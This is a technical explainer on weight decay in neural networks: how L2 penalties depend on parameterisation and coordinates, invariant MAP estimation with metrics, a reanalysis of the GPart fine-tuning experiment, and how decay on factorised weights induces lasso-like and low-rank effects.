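# Weight decay, parameterisation and natural-gradient methods in neural network training

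## Weights, penalties and coordinates: the background

Weight decay is a technique for training neural networks in which each update multiplies the weights by a number slightly below one, so weights drift towards zero unless the training data keep them large. It is usually explained as a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector. That length depends on the units of the vector's entries and on the network's parameterisation, which is the rule that turns the weights into a function. The same network can be parameterised in many ways, and the same decay setting can favour different functions under different parameterisations. Natural-gradient methods measure a training step by how much it changes the network's predictions rather than how far the weights move, so it is not obvious what a penalty on the size of the weights should mean in these methods.

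### Loss, gradient and penalty

A neural network is a function f(x; θ) that takes an input x, such as an image or a stretch of text, and returns an output. The parameters θ = (θ₁, …, θ_d) are a list of numbers, most of them weights that multiply the signals passing from one layer to the next. Training compares the outputs with the desired answers yᵢ on N examples and averages the errors into a loss:

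L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; θ))

The gradient ∇L lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. Gradient descent repeats the step θ ← θ − η∇L, where η is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a gradient estimated from a small random batch of examples.

This rule implies a choice of geometry. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, derive the rule by finding the small change d that minimises dᵀ∇L + (1/2η)‖d‖². The first term is the predicted change in the loss, and the second penalises distance moved. The solution is d = −η∇L. The distance is Euclidean, so a change of 0.01 incurs the same penalty in every parameter, whatever that parameter does in the network.

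The L2 penalty uses the same Euclidean length, now measured from the origin. It turns the loss into L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² = θ₁² + … + θ_d². The gradient of the new term is λθ, so one step of gradient descent becomes

θ ← θ − η(∇L + λθ) = (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L.

The right-hand side is the weight-decay update, so the penalty and weight decay are the same for plain gradient descent. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the decay factor 1 − ηλ is 0.999, and a weight with no gradient from the data loses about 63% of its size in a thousand steps.

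Where the data supply a gradient, training settles where that gradient and the decay balance. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, considers one weight w with loss (a/2)(w − c)², which is smallest at w = c. With decay of strength λ, training settles at ac/(a + λ), so decay moves the solution more where the loss is flatter. The weight ends at 91% of c when the curvature a is ten times λ, and at half of c when a equals λ.

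### Where penalty and decay separate

Most large networks do not train by plain gradient descent. Their optimisers multiply the gradient by a matrix C⁻¹ before taking the step, and C is then the preconditioner. Adam, for years the default, uses a diagonal C built from the recent size of each parameter's gradient. There are now two places to put the decay:

- L2 penalty: θ ← (I − ηλC⁻¹)θ − ηC⁻¹∇L
- decoupled weight decay: θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − ηC⁻¹∇L

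With an L2 penalty, C⁻¹ multiplies the penalty's gradient as well as the loss gradient. Decoupled decay skips this preconditioning and shrinks every weight by the same fraction. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that no choice of L2 coefficient makes the two updates agree unless C is a multiple of the identity. They called Adam with decoupled decay AdamW. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes that L2 penalties and decoupled decay differ even for SGD with momentum, because each step uses a running sum of past gradients, which would include the penalty's gradient.

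Pethick, Antonakopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale*, write SGD, AdamW and several newer optimisers as cases of the decoupled update with different choices of C. They acknowledge that they add the decay term ad hoc so that all the methods fit one template. The geometry that produces C does not by itself produce the factor (1 − ηλ).

Papers define λ differently, so published values can't always be compared directly. Loshchilov and Hutter shrink the weights by (1 − λ), with no learning rate in the factor, so for SGD their λ corresponds to an L2 coefficient of λ/η. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) shrink them by (1 − ηλ), and report that λ = 0.1 has become a kind of default for pretraining language models.

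### Why shrink the weights at all

Loshchilov and Hutter trace the weight decay update to Hanson and Pratt in 1988. Krogh and Hertz (1991) gave an early proof that it helps, for a network that is linear in its weights, in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*. In their set-up, a "teacher" with weights u produces the correct answers, and a student with weights w learns from p examples. If there are fewer examples than weights, the examples determine w only in some directions. The training error is flat in the others, so many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. Plain gradient descent leaves the student's initial component in the flat directions unchanged. Any decay, however small, shrinks that component as e^(−λt), and training ends at the shortest vector that fits the data, which they state is the best choice on average.

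Their other result is that if the targets carry random errors of variance σ², some decay stops the student from fitting the noise. The best decay strength does not depend on the training inputs. It is λ = σ²/ū², where ū² is the mean square of the teacher's weights.

The argument is looser for networks with hidden layers, where the valley is curved. Krogh and Hertz concede that in general nobody can prove the shortest vector is the best one, and they appeal to Ockham's razor instead. They also tested a network of about 8,400 weights on NetTalk, a task of pronouncing English words. A decay of 0.00008 clearly lowered the squared error on 1,000 unseen words. It also lowered the share of wrong phonemes, but by less. The appeal to Ockham's razor assumes that a short weight vector means a simple function, which may be true in one set of coordinates but not in another.

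Overfitting is less of a concern when a language model trains on each piece of text about once. According to Apte, the current view is that training examples far outnumber weights, so decay mainly serves to steady training and lower the final loss. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, found evidence for this in a language model with 124 million parameters. Even without decay, the gap between training loss and test loss was close to zero, so there was no overfitting for a regulariser to reduce. Decay with λ = 0.1 or 0.3 still lowered the training loss and prevented runs in a low-precision number format from diverging.

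I would not call the matter settled, though, and neither of the two roles is secure.

*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that models of a billion parameters, trained in a single pass over 96 billion tokens, gained nothing from weight decay and converged faster without it. Han and colleagues, however, found that decay still has a regularising effect in single-pass training. In their models of up to four billion parameters, larger decay reduced overfitting and improved results after fine-tuning. In one model with a long training run, λ = 0.1 gave a lower validation loss than 0.3 or 1.0, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning.

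The claim that weight decay steadies training also needs a qualification. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) tracked the sharpness of the loss, meaning its largest curvature, in small image classifiers. Weight decay slowed the rise in sharpness. In one fully connected network, it held the sharpness near 80, below the standard formula's prediction of about 100. The loss still rose and fell from step to step, as it does when gradient descent runs at the limit of its stability.

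### Changing coordinates

A reparameterisation is a smooth, invertible map ψ = φ(θ) from one list of parameters to another. Its Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives ∂ψᵢ/∂θⱼ, and it converts small changes in θ into small changes in ψ. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) describes how each kind of object on the parameter space transforms under such a map, including the metric. A metric is a positive-definite matrix G that gives a small change d the squared length dᵀGd. The Euclidean metric is G = I.

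Suppose ψ₁ = 10θ₁ and all other parameters are unchanged. Then J is diagonal, its first diagonal entry is 10, and the others are 1. Take a point where θ₁ = 2 and the slope of the loss in θ₁ is 5.

| Object | Rule | In θ₁ | In ψ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | L̂(ψ) = L(φ⁻¹(ψ)) | L at θ₁ = 2 | the same value, at ψ₁ = 20 |
| Small change | d becomes Jd | 0.1 | 1 |
| Gradient | ∇L becomes J⁻ᵀ∇L | 5 | 0.5 |
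| Metric | G becomes J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹ | 1 | 0.01 |

The parameter change grows tenfold and the slope shrinks tenfold, so the predicted change in the loss is 0.5 either way. The squared length is also the same, since 1 × 0.1² in the old coordinates and 0.01 × 1² in the new both equal 0.01. For a nonlinear map, J varies from point to point. For example, if ψ = log θ, then J = 1/θ, which is 10 at θ = 0.1 and 0.1 at θ = 10.

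Gradient descent does not follow these rules. In the old coordinates it moves θ₁ by −5η. In the new ones it moves ψ₁ by −0.5η, which moves θ₁ by only −0.05η, a hundred times less. Kristiadi and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to a missing metric. The full step is −ηG⁻¹∇L, and the usual formula omits G because it equals I in the original coordinates. In the new coordinates G⁻¹ has the entry 100, so the step in ψ₁ is −50η and θ₁ moves by −5η as before. Any metric that transforms by its rule gives matching steps in both coordinate systems, exactly if the map between them is linear and in the limit of small steps if it is nonlinear. Ordinary training code instead uses G = I in whatever coordinates the programmer picked. The natural gradient avoids the problem by computing its metric from the model's predictions.

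### Symmetry and redundancy

A reparameterisation, such as ψ₁ = 10θ₁, changes the coordinates and matches each old parameter setting one-to-one with a new setting that gives the same function. A symmetry connects different points in the same parameter space that give the same function. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals in a layer to a standard mean and spread, creates a symmetry because doubling the weights that feed it leaves the output unchanged, although their squared length quadruples. Zhang and colleagues point out that this squared length can be made as small as one likes without altering the function, so the penalty places no real constraint on what such a layer computes.

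A redundant parameterisation has more parameters than are needed to represent its functions. For example, the single weight in f(x) = wx can be written as a product, w = ab. Every point on the curve ab = 6, such as (2, 3) or (1, 6), then gives the same weight, w = 6. The Jacobian of the map from (a, b) to w is the row (b, a), which has no inverse, so the table's rules for gradients and metrics cannot convert from w to (a, b) and back. Redundancy brings symmetries, which are transformations of the parameters that leave the function unchanged, such as doubling a and halving b. The redundancy itself is a property of the whole map from parameters to functions.

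Large networks are redundant, in that some changes to their parameters leave the predictions unchanged. Kristiadi and colleagues note that the Fisher matrix, the metric behind the natural gradient, is then singular because it gives these changes zero length. In practice, people add a multiple of the identity to the matrix before inverting it, which is known as damping.

### Width conventions

The literature on scaling up networks also uses the word "parameterisation", but not to mean a pure change of coordinates. For a hidden layer with n inputs, the standard convention draws the initial weights with variance 1/n and uses them directly. The NTK convention, used in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018), draws them with variance 1 and multiplies the layer's output by 1/√n. At n = 100, an NTK weight is ten times the standard weight for the same function, which is the rescaling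 in the table applied to a whole layer. Both conventions allow the same functions and give the same distribution of functions at the start of training.

The standard and NTK parameterisations need different learning rates to follow the same training path. Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, define a width parameterisation as a prescription for each layer's initial variance, multiplier and learning rate. After a switch from standard to NTK, SGD needs a learning rate 100 times larger in a layer with n = 100, and Adam needs one 10 times larger. Jacot and colleagues accordingly used a learning rate of 1.0, and compared the behaviour to that of a classical network of width 100 with a rate of 0.01. Switching convention while keeping a single learning rate for all layers therefore changes the training as well as the coordinates. *How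 to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) makes the stronger claim that such parameterisations "effectively only induce layerwise learning rates".

Everett and colleagues show that the standard and NTK conventions are equivalent with the right learning rates. A third convention, the maximal update parameterisation (muP), is not equivalent to them. Its outputs at the start of training shrink as 1/√n, so it starts from different functions, whereas a change of coordinates would leave the starting function unchanged. The equivalences hold for exact arithmetic. In experiments with models of up to 26.8 billion parameters, equivalent conventions performed very similarly once the researchers dealt with a rounding problem in Adam.

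Those main experiments used no weight decay. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (2025) shows that the standard and NTK conventions are equivalent for a regularised loss, again with a separate learning rate for each layer. This equivalence requires the penalty to transform along with the rest of the loss. In practice, though, each convention is used with a penalty on the plain squared length of its own weights. For the same function at n = 100, the squared length of the layer's NTK weights is 100 times that of its standard weights.

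## Why a squared-length penalty depends on the choice of coordinates

When a programmer switches a layer from the standard to the NTK convention, dividing λ by the layer's width restores the original penalty. Most changes of coordinates have no such easy remedy. The general argument against penalising squared length runs as follows:

1. A change of coordinates leaves the set of available functions as it was.
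2. A regulariser should rank functions, so that training settles on some rather than others that fit the data about as well.
3. The squared length of the parameter vector changes with the coordinates.
4. The ranking therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

If the argument is right, the claim that weight decay favours simple functions is incomplete until someone specifies the coordinates.

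### A coin with two penalties

Take a coin that landed heads 9 times in 10. The model has one parameter, and its whole output is the probability p of heads. The average loss is the negative log-likelihood,

L(p) = −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = 0.9. The log-odds z = log(p/(1 − p)) describe the same coin in another coordinate. They run over all real numbers, and a fair coin has z = 0.

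Let λ = 0.1. A penalty on the log-odds adds 0.05z² to the loss. The slope of the loss in z is p − 0.9, so the minimum satisfies

p − 0.9 + 0.1z = 0,

which gives z ≈ 1.24 and p ≈ 0.776. A penalty on p adds 0.05p² instead. The minimum then satisfies

−0.9/p + 0.1/(1 − p) + 0.1p = 0,

which gives p ≈ 0.891.

A squared-length penalty ranks coins differently depending on whether the parameter is the probability p or its log-odds. The squared log-odds are 0 for a fair coin and 1.92 for a coin with p = 0.2, so a penalty on the log-odds favours the fair coin. The squared probabilities are 0.25 and 0.04, so a penalty on p favours the biased coin. As λ grows, the log-odds penalty pulls p towards 1/2, while the penalty on p pulls it towards 0.

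Adjusting λ does not make the two penalties equivalent. With λ = 0.0041, the log-odds penalty also gives 0.891. But for a coin that landed heads once in 10 flips, the same λ gives 0.109, which is above the observed 0.1. The penalty on p with λ = 0.1 gives 0.099, which is below it.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of origin, not from how distance is measured. If the penalty is applied to the probability of tails, q = 1 − p, instead of to p, the distance between any two coins stays the same. The estimate still moves, to p ≈ 0.901, because the penalty now pulls it towards q = 0. A squared-length penalty therefore depends on both the metric and the point from which length is measured.

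### How far the premises hold

A change of coordinates, by definition, preserves the set of functions the network can represent, but some changes that programmers make to the parameters shrink that set. For instance, writing a weight as w = e^ψ excludes zero and negative weights, so the network can no longer represent functions that require them.

Kristiadi and colleagues argue that even the standard and NTK conventions are not reparameterisations of each other, because a true change of coordinates would preserve every derived quantity. One such quantity is the neural tangent kernel, which compares the gradients of the network's output at two inputs. As width grows, it diverges in the standard convention and converges in the NTK one. Yet the two conventions allow the same functions, and the kernels differ only because each convention sets the metric to G = I in its own coordinates, so the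 dispute is about the choice of metric.

Whether a regulariser should rank functions depends on its purpose. An L2 penalty directly ranks parameter settings, including settings that give the same function. For example, *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) shows that in a small network where one weight multiplies another, the penalty is lowest, among settings that give the same function, when the two weights have equal squares. One can still rank functions by the lowest penalty of any setting that produces each, so redundant settings alone do not rule out using the penalty to rank functions. The case for ranking functions is weaker where weight decay mainly steadies training, as it seems to in some language models. Dependence on coordinates is then no worse a defect in the decay coefficient λ than in the learning rate.

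Most maps change length, but rotations about the origin preserve it. Multiplying every parameter by the same constant c multiplies the squared length by c². This leaves the ranking by length unchanged, and dividing λ by c² restores the original penalty. Stretching the coordinates by different factors requires a separate λ for each coordinate. A nonlinear map, such as the one between p and z, can't be corrected by rescaling λ in this way.

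That leaves the word "arbitrary", on which most of the disagreement turns.

### The most probable parameter

A common defence of the L2 penalty gives it a probabilistic meaning. Suppose that, before seeing any data, one believes that each parameter follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance σ². This belief is the prior. Bayes' rule multiplies its density by the probability of the data to give the posterior density, up to a constant. If L is the average negative log-likelihood over N examples, the negative logarithm of the posterior density is

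N·L(θ) + ‖θ‖²/(2σ²) + constant.

Minimising the L2-penalised loss with λ = 1/(Nσ²) therefore finds the peak of the posterior, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks* (Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes this and the absolute-value penalty produced by a Laplace prior as the most common forms of MAP estimation. For the coin, with ten tosses and λ = 0.1, the log-odds penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior on z with variance 1.

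This might seem to answer the argument, since a belief about coins should not depend on the notation. The belief does not, but the peak of its density does. A density is probability per unit of the coordinate, and a change of coordinates stretches the units. If ψ = φ(θ) has Jacobian J, then

q(ψ) = q(θ) / |det J|.

Moving the Gaussian belief about z into the coordinate p multiplies its density by dz/dp = 1/(p(1 − p)). The posterior density in p is then proportional to p⁸e^(−z²/2). It peaks where 8(1 − p) = z, at p ≈ 0.815, whereas the posterior density in z peaks at p ≈ 0.776. The data and the belief are the same in both calculations, whereas penalising p instead of z changed the belief. Both calculations give the same probability to any range of values of p and differ only in which single value is most probable. *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) also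 uses a coin to make this point.

Changing coordinates can reverse what the penalty favours. In *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023) fitted a noisy curve with a weighted sum of bell-shaped bumps, using a standard Gaussian prior on the weights. They then repeated the fit with 1/θ as the parameter in place of each weight θ. The effective prior on θ became proportional to θ²e^(−θ²/2), which is zero at θ = 0 and largest at θ = ±√2, so the preference for small weights disappeared. The new fit used more bumps and was less smooth.

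They also show that using the coordinate (θ − θ₀)³ makes any chosen θ₀ the most probable parameter, whatever the data. The Jacobian is zero at θ₀, so the density in the new coordinate is infinite there. This map is not strictly a reparameterisation, because its inverse is not smooth at θ₀. Adding a term ε(θ − θ₀) makes the inverse smooth, and a small enough ε keeps the peak as close to θ₀ as desired.

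Kristiadi and colleagues note that the result of maximising a density depends on the choice of coordinates, even when the optimiser is invariant to that choice. Natural gradient descent can follow the same path in two coordinate systems only if the objective is the same in both, and changing coordinates adds a Jacobian term to the log density that makes the objectives different.

Averaging predictions over the whole posterior would avoid the problem, because the average is the same in any coordinates, as Qiu and colleagues point out. Large networks require approximations, however, which can introduce a related fault. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) show in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* that common approximate posteriors give different densities to weight settings that compute identical functions. They attribute part of the poor fit of one such method,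 the Laplace approximation, to this fault.

### Carrying the metric along

The main reply, from Kristiadi and colleagues, is to transform the metric G along with the parameters, as they also recommend for gradient descent. The penalty θᵀGθ then keeps its value under a linear change of coordinates.

For a nonlinear change of coordinates, the corresponding penalty is the squared distance from the old origin, measured along the shortest path in the transformed metric. In practice, one can write the old coordinate in terms of the new one and substitute it into the penalty. For the coin, this means adding 0.05(log(p/(1 − p)))² to the loss and minimising over p, which again gives p = 0.776.

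A similar step makes the most probable parameter independent of the choice of coordinates. A metric determines volumes as well as lengths, and a small box of coordinate size dθ has volume √det G(θ) dθ. Kristiadi and colleagues divide the density by √det G(θ), which gives probability per unit of this volume instead of per unit of the coordinate. A change of coordinates with Jacobian J divides both the density and √det G by |det J|, so their ratio is unchanged and its peak stays at the same function.

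If G = 1 in the log-odds coordinate, then the metric in the coordinate p is 1/(p(1 − p))², and its square root is 1/(p(1 − p)). Dividing by that square root removes the factor that moved the peak from 0.776 to 0.815.

Jermyn (2005), in *Invariant Bayesian estimation on manifolds*, used a metric to define an invariant MAP estimate for parameters in general, so the repair did not originate with neural networks. *Riemannian Laplace Approximation with the Fisher Metric* (2023) applies the same division under the name "Hausdorff MAP", and finds that a good approximation to the posterior can be centred on either this peak or the ordinary one.

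### Which metric to start from

The reply shows how to keep an answer fixed once a metric is chosen, but it does not determine which metric to use. For the coin, with the same ten tosses and the same Gaussian belief about z, three different metrics give different answers. One of these metrics is the Fisher metric, which measures a change in the parameter by its effect on the predicted distribution.

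| Metric | Its value in z | Its value in p | Most probable p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean in the log-odds | 1 | 1/(p(1 − p))² | 0.776 |
| Fisher | p(1 − p) | 1/(p(1 − p)) | 0.794 |
| Euclidean in the probability | (p(1 − p))² | 1 | 0.815 |

Each answer is invariant, meaning that people working in z and in p will agree on it if they use the same metric, so invariance is not a reason to prefer one row to another.

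Kristiadi and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves, and argue that invariance should not decide which metric to use. The Fisher metric has the practical advantage that if a programmer rewrites the model in new coordinates, standard software automatically computes the correctly transformed matrix. But a family of matrices built from the derivatives of the network's outputs, including the Gauss-Newton matrix, shares this advantage. Kristiadi and colleagues would rather judge the Fisher metric by its statistical efficiency and its guarantees in optimisation. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) similarly treats invariance as necessary but far from sufficient for measures of how sharp a minimum is.

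Jermyn argues that a further criterion for Bayesian estimates makes the choice of metric unique. One consequence is that Jeffreys' prior, a standard way to express complete ignorance, provides no regularisation. Its density is proportional to √det F, where F is the Fisher matrix, and with this prior Jermyn's invariant MAP estimate reduces to maximum likelihood. For the coin, the estimate stays at p = 0.9. An invariant procedure shrinks the estimate only if the prior supplies information beyond the metric's volume.

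Large networks add a further difficulty because their Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices are singular. Roy and colleagues therefore call the Gauss-Newton matrix only a pseudo-metric. When G is singular, its determinant is zero, so we cannot divide a density by √det G. Damping makes the determinant positive, but the term it adds is Euclidean in the programmer's own coordinates, so the result again depends on the choice of coordinates.

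Looking for the most probable function instead of the most probable parameter still requires a choice. Qiu and colleagues show that a density over functions also needs a metric, which means choosing the inputs at which to compare two functions and how much weight to give each input. In their synthetic regression task, with test inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the method did best when the comparison inputs covered the same range and worse when they covered only −0.1 to 0.1.

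### Coordinates that carry knowledge

Another reply is that the penalty does depend on the coordinates, but the choice of coordinates isn't arbitrary. For a newly minted coin, log-odds are a sensible scale because the penalty pulls towards fairness, and swapping heads and tails only changes the sign of z. If p is instead the share of people with a rare disease, a pull towards p = 0 may better match what we already know.

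Krogh and Hertz's formula for the best decay in a linear network, λ = σ²/ū², depends on the typical square of the true weights, ū². It uses one λ for all the weights, which suits a problem where the true weights have similar typical sizes. Multiplying one coordinate by ten makes the typical square of that weight a hundred times larger and its best λ a hundred times smaller. Equal decay for every weight therefore assumes similar typical sizes, and a change of coordinates can make that assumption false.

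Little theory of this kind exists for deep networks, but people have a lot of experience training them. Qiu and colleagues question whether the lack of invariance matters much in practice, since "we are not reparametrizing our models on the fly". People developed today's models and training methods together with the standard parameterisations, so a default such as λ = 0.1 may reflect much trial and error that nobody has written down as a prior.

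This is a reasonable defence of a default used in familiar coordinates, but it is weaker when the coordinates change. People change coordinates when they switch width conventions or fine-tune a model through a small set of new parameters.

### The GPart experiment

Mandica, Brzozowski and colleagues (2026) tested such a change directly in *GPart*. Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a new task, and GPart does so with very few trainable numbers. In RoBERTa-base, a language model often used for text classification, GPart adapts 14,155,776 weights. It assigns them at random to 23,040 groups of about n = 614 weights and gives each group one trainable number θⱼ. Every weight in the group moves by θⱼ/√n from its pretrained value.

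The factor 1/√n makes the map from θ to Δw, the change in the model's weights, length-preserving (isometric). Since ‖Δw‖² = ‖θ‖², decay on θ is the same as decay on Δw. It pulls the model towards its pretrained weights, which hold what it has already learned, rather than towards zero. This equality does not hold in general for LoRA, a popular method that writes Δw as a product of two matrices.

For comparison, Mandica and colleagues removed the factor 1/√n, so that each weight moves by θⱼ and ‖Δw‖² = n‖θ‖². Both versions start from the pretrained model and can reach the same models. With about 23,000 trainable parameters, the length-preserving version averaged 84.1 on six tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and the version without the factor averaged 80.7. On a larger model, RoBERTa-large, the averages were 86.3 and 84.8, respectively.

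The gap is uneven across tasks. On the smaller model, about four-fifths of it comes from CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, where the scores were 60.6 and 44.7. On the larger model, the version without length preservation scored higher on one task, MRPC, with 89.0 against 87.2. Each score is the median of three runs.

Mandica and colleagues attribute the gap to weight decay. They argue that without the factor 1/√n, the same λ regularises the change in the weights n times too weakly. This is correct for an L2 penalty, where λ‖θ‖² must become nλ‖θ‖² to penalise the same Δw equally. But they trained with AdamW, for which the calculation is different.

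Let u be the step direction that Adam computes. Adam divides each gradient by its recent size, so multiplying all the gradients by √n leaves u practically unchanged. The length-preserving version follows

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − ηu.

The other version reaches the same weights with θ′ = θ/√n. Dividing the update by √n gives

θ′ ← (1 − ηλ)θ′ − (η/√n)u.

This is AdamW with learning rate η/√n and decay λ√n. The published settings for the length-preserving version are η = 0.005 and λ = 0.1, so the equivalent settings for the other version on RoBERTa-base are a learning rate of about 0.0002 and a decay of about 2.5. If the learning rate is converted but the decay is left at 0.1, the decay is too small by a factor of about 25, not 614.

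Mandica and colleagues tuned the second version's optimisation settings separately to make the comparison fair, but they do not state whether λ was among those settings. If they had tried the equivalent pair, the two versions would have followed the same path apart from the effects of rounding, small differences in group size and the small constant that Adam adds for stability. The gap of 3.4 points therefore suggests the search missed that pair.

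If the search found the right learning rate but left λ at 0.1, weight decay plausibly explains the gap. Over 10,000 steps at a constant learning rate, a parameter with no gradient from the data would keep about 82% of its size, compared with 0.7% in the length-preserving version. If the learning rate was still too high, oversized steps could have caused the gap instead. Running the second version at η = 0.0002, once with λ = 0.1 and once with λ = 2.5, would separate the two explanations.

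## What weight decay penalises when weights are products

Dropping the factor 1/√n from GPart only rescaled its L2 penalty, so a different λ could undo the change. When a weight is a product of trainable factors, an L2 penalty on the factors has a different shape from one on the weight itself, so no choice of λ can make the two equivalent. Such products occur in attention layers, LoRA and networks of ReLU neurons.

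### One weight, two factors

Write a single weight as w = uv and apply the L2 penalty to u and v. Many pairs of factors give the same w, at different cost. For w = 6, the sum u² + v² is 37 for the pair (1, 6) and 12 for the pair (√6, √6). The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means gives the lowest possible penalty:

(λ/2)(u² + v²) ≥ λ|uv| = λ|w|,

with equality when |u| = |v|. A penalty on w itself would be (λ/2)w². Statisticians call the squared penalty "ridge" and the absolute-value penalty "lasso", so decaying the factors turns a ridge penalty on w into a lasso penalty.

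The ridge and lasso penalties differ most near zero, where ridge's slope falls to zero and lasso's stays at λ. For the loss ½(w − c)² with λ = 0.5, ridge divides the target c by 1 + λ, so 0.3 shrinks to 0.2 and 4 shrinks to 2.67. Lasso subtracts λ and stops at zero, so 0.3 shrinks to 0 and 4 shrinks to 3.5.

### Why the factors balance

The lasso result requires |u| = |v|, which comes from the penalty rather than the loss. Doubling u and halving v leaves w, and therefore the loss, unchanged. At a minimum of the penalised loss, no rescaling that preserves w can lower the penalty, so the factors must have equal size.

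Training approaches this balance at a rate we can calculate. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is L′(w)v for u and L′(w)u for v. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps,

du/dt = −L′(w)v − λu and dv/dt = −L′(w)u − λv.

Multiplying these by 2u and 2v and subtracting cancels the loss terms:

d(u² − v²)/dt = −2λ(u² − v²).

The imbalance therefore shrinks as e^(−2λt), and without decay it never changes. For small steps of size η, the imbalance falls by a factor of e about every 1/(2ηλ) steps, which is 5,000 steps when η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1.

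The same equations explain how shrinking each factor in proportion to its size can drive w all the way to zero. Once the factors balance, their product follows

dw/dt = −2|w|(L′(w) + λ sign(w)).

The pull of decay weakens as w shrinks, but so does the pull of the data, because each factor's gradient contains the other factor. Decay therefore drives w to zero if the slope of the loss near w = 0 is less than λ. For the target 0.3, that slope is 0.3, so w goes to zero when λ = 0.5.

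The equivalence with lasso applies only to minima. Until the factors balance, the penalty is larger than λ|w|, so a run that stops early may never have had a lasso penalty.

### More factors

The argument extends to a product of D factors, w = ω₁ω₂⋯ω_D. The mean of their squares is at least |w|^(2/D), so

(λ/D)(ω₁² + … + ω_D²) ≥ λ|w|^(2/D),

again with equality when all the factors have the same size. Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Weight Factorization*, proved that the two penalised losses have matching local and global minima when every weight of a network is such a product. They credit Hoff's 2017 work on linear models with the two-factor version. It is useful because the lasso penalty has a kink at zero, around which SGD oscillates, while the penalty on the factors is smooth.

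With λ = 0.5 and the loss ½(w − c)², the lowest penalised loss occurs at these values:

| Form of the weight | Least penalty | Target 0.3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | (λ/2)w² | 0.2 | 2.67 |
| Two factors | λ\|w\| | 0 | 3.5 |
| Four factors | λ\|w\|^(1/2) | 0 | 3.87 |

As the number of factors D increases, weight decay penalises small weights more and large weights less. For D > 2 the penalty is no longer convex, and the corresponding measure of size is a quasi-norm.

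When a weight is a product of three or more factors, zero is also a local minimum whatever the target, and a weight that starts close to zero can stay there. This happens because the data loss's gradient for each factor is proportional to the product of at least two others, so near zero it shrinks faster than the gradient from weight decay. Kolb and colleagues found that standard initialisation consistently failed with more than two factors (D > 2), since a product of several small random numbers is usually tiny. They made the initial factors larger and excluded starting values too close to zero.

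Sparsity also depended on the learning rate. In a small image classifier with D = 4, a high learning rate produced a model that was 99.4% sparse, while a low rate generalised equally well but did not produce sparse weights. Training may therefore not find the sparse minimum even when the minima match.

### Matrices and neurons

For matrices, the singular values play the part of |w|. They are the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions, and the number of non-zero ones is the matrix's rank. The squared Frobenius norm ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries, which equals the sum of the squared singular values. The nuclear norm ‖W‖₊ is the plain sum of the singular values. If W = BA, then

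½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) ≥ ‖BA‖₊,

with equality when BᵀB = AAᵀ, the matrix form of |u| = |v|. Decay on W is therefore a ridge penalty on its singular values, while decay on the factors is a lasso penalty on them and can remove whole directions.

Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, solve a two-layer linear network with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. Suppose the best fit without decay has singular values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. By their formula, weight decay on the two factors with λ = 0.5 reduces these to 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, so the rank falls from five to three. The same decay on a single matrix divides all five values by 1.5, which leaves the rank at five.

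A ReLU neuron computes max(0, b·x) from its input weights b and passes the result on through its output weights a. Doubling b and halving a leaves the network's output unchanged, so the same argument gives a least penalty of λ‖a‖‖b‖. A neuron with ‖b‖ = 5 and ‖a‖ = 0.2 has a penalty of 12.52λ before balancing and λ after. In a network with one hidden layer, the sum of these products is a lasso penalty on neurons, which can eliminate whole neurons. In deeper networks, a weight between two hidden layers is an output weight of one neuron and an input weight of another, so the penalty no longer separates into one product per neuron, although balance still holds at each neuron.

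### Attention layers

In a transformer, attention lets each token (a word or piece of a word) draw on information from other tokens. Each attention head uses a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K to score how relevant one token is to another, and the scores depend only on the product W_KᵀW_Q. The head's value matrix and output projection also affect its output only through their product. Weight decay normally acts on the four matrices separately.

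Kobayashi and colleagues proved that every local minimum of the L2-penalised loss corresponds to a local minimum of the nuclear-norm-penalised loss, when the product's rank is limited to what the head allows. They also proved that under gradient flow the gap between the two losses shrinks exponentially, provided the factors stay bounded. The pressure towards low rank can therefore begin long before training converges. The two losses still have different gradients, so training on them can lead to different minima.

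They then trained a language model with 125 million parameters on the Pile, a large text collection, using AdamW. They measured rank as the share of singular values, counted from the largest down, needed to reach 95% of the total. Raising the weight decay on the attention matrices lowered this share markedly, and the common setting λ = 0.1 already had a visible effect.

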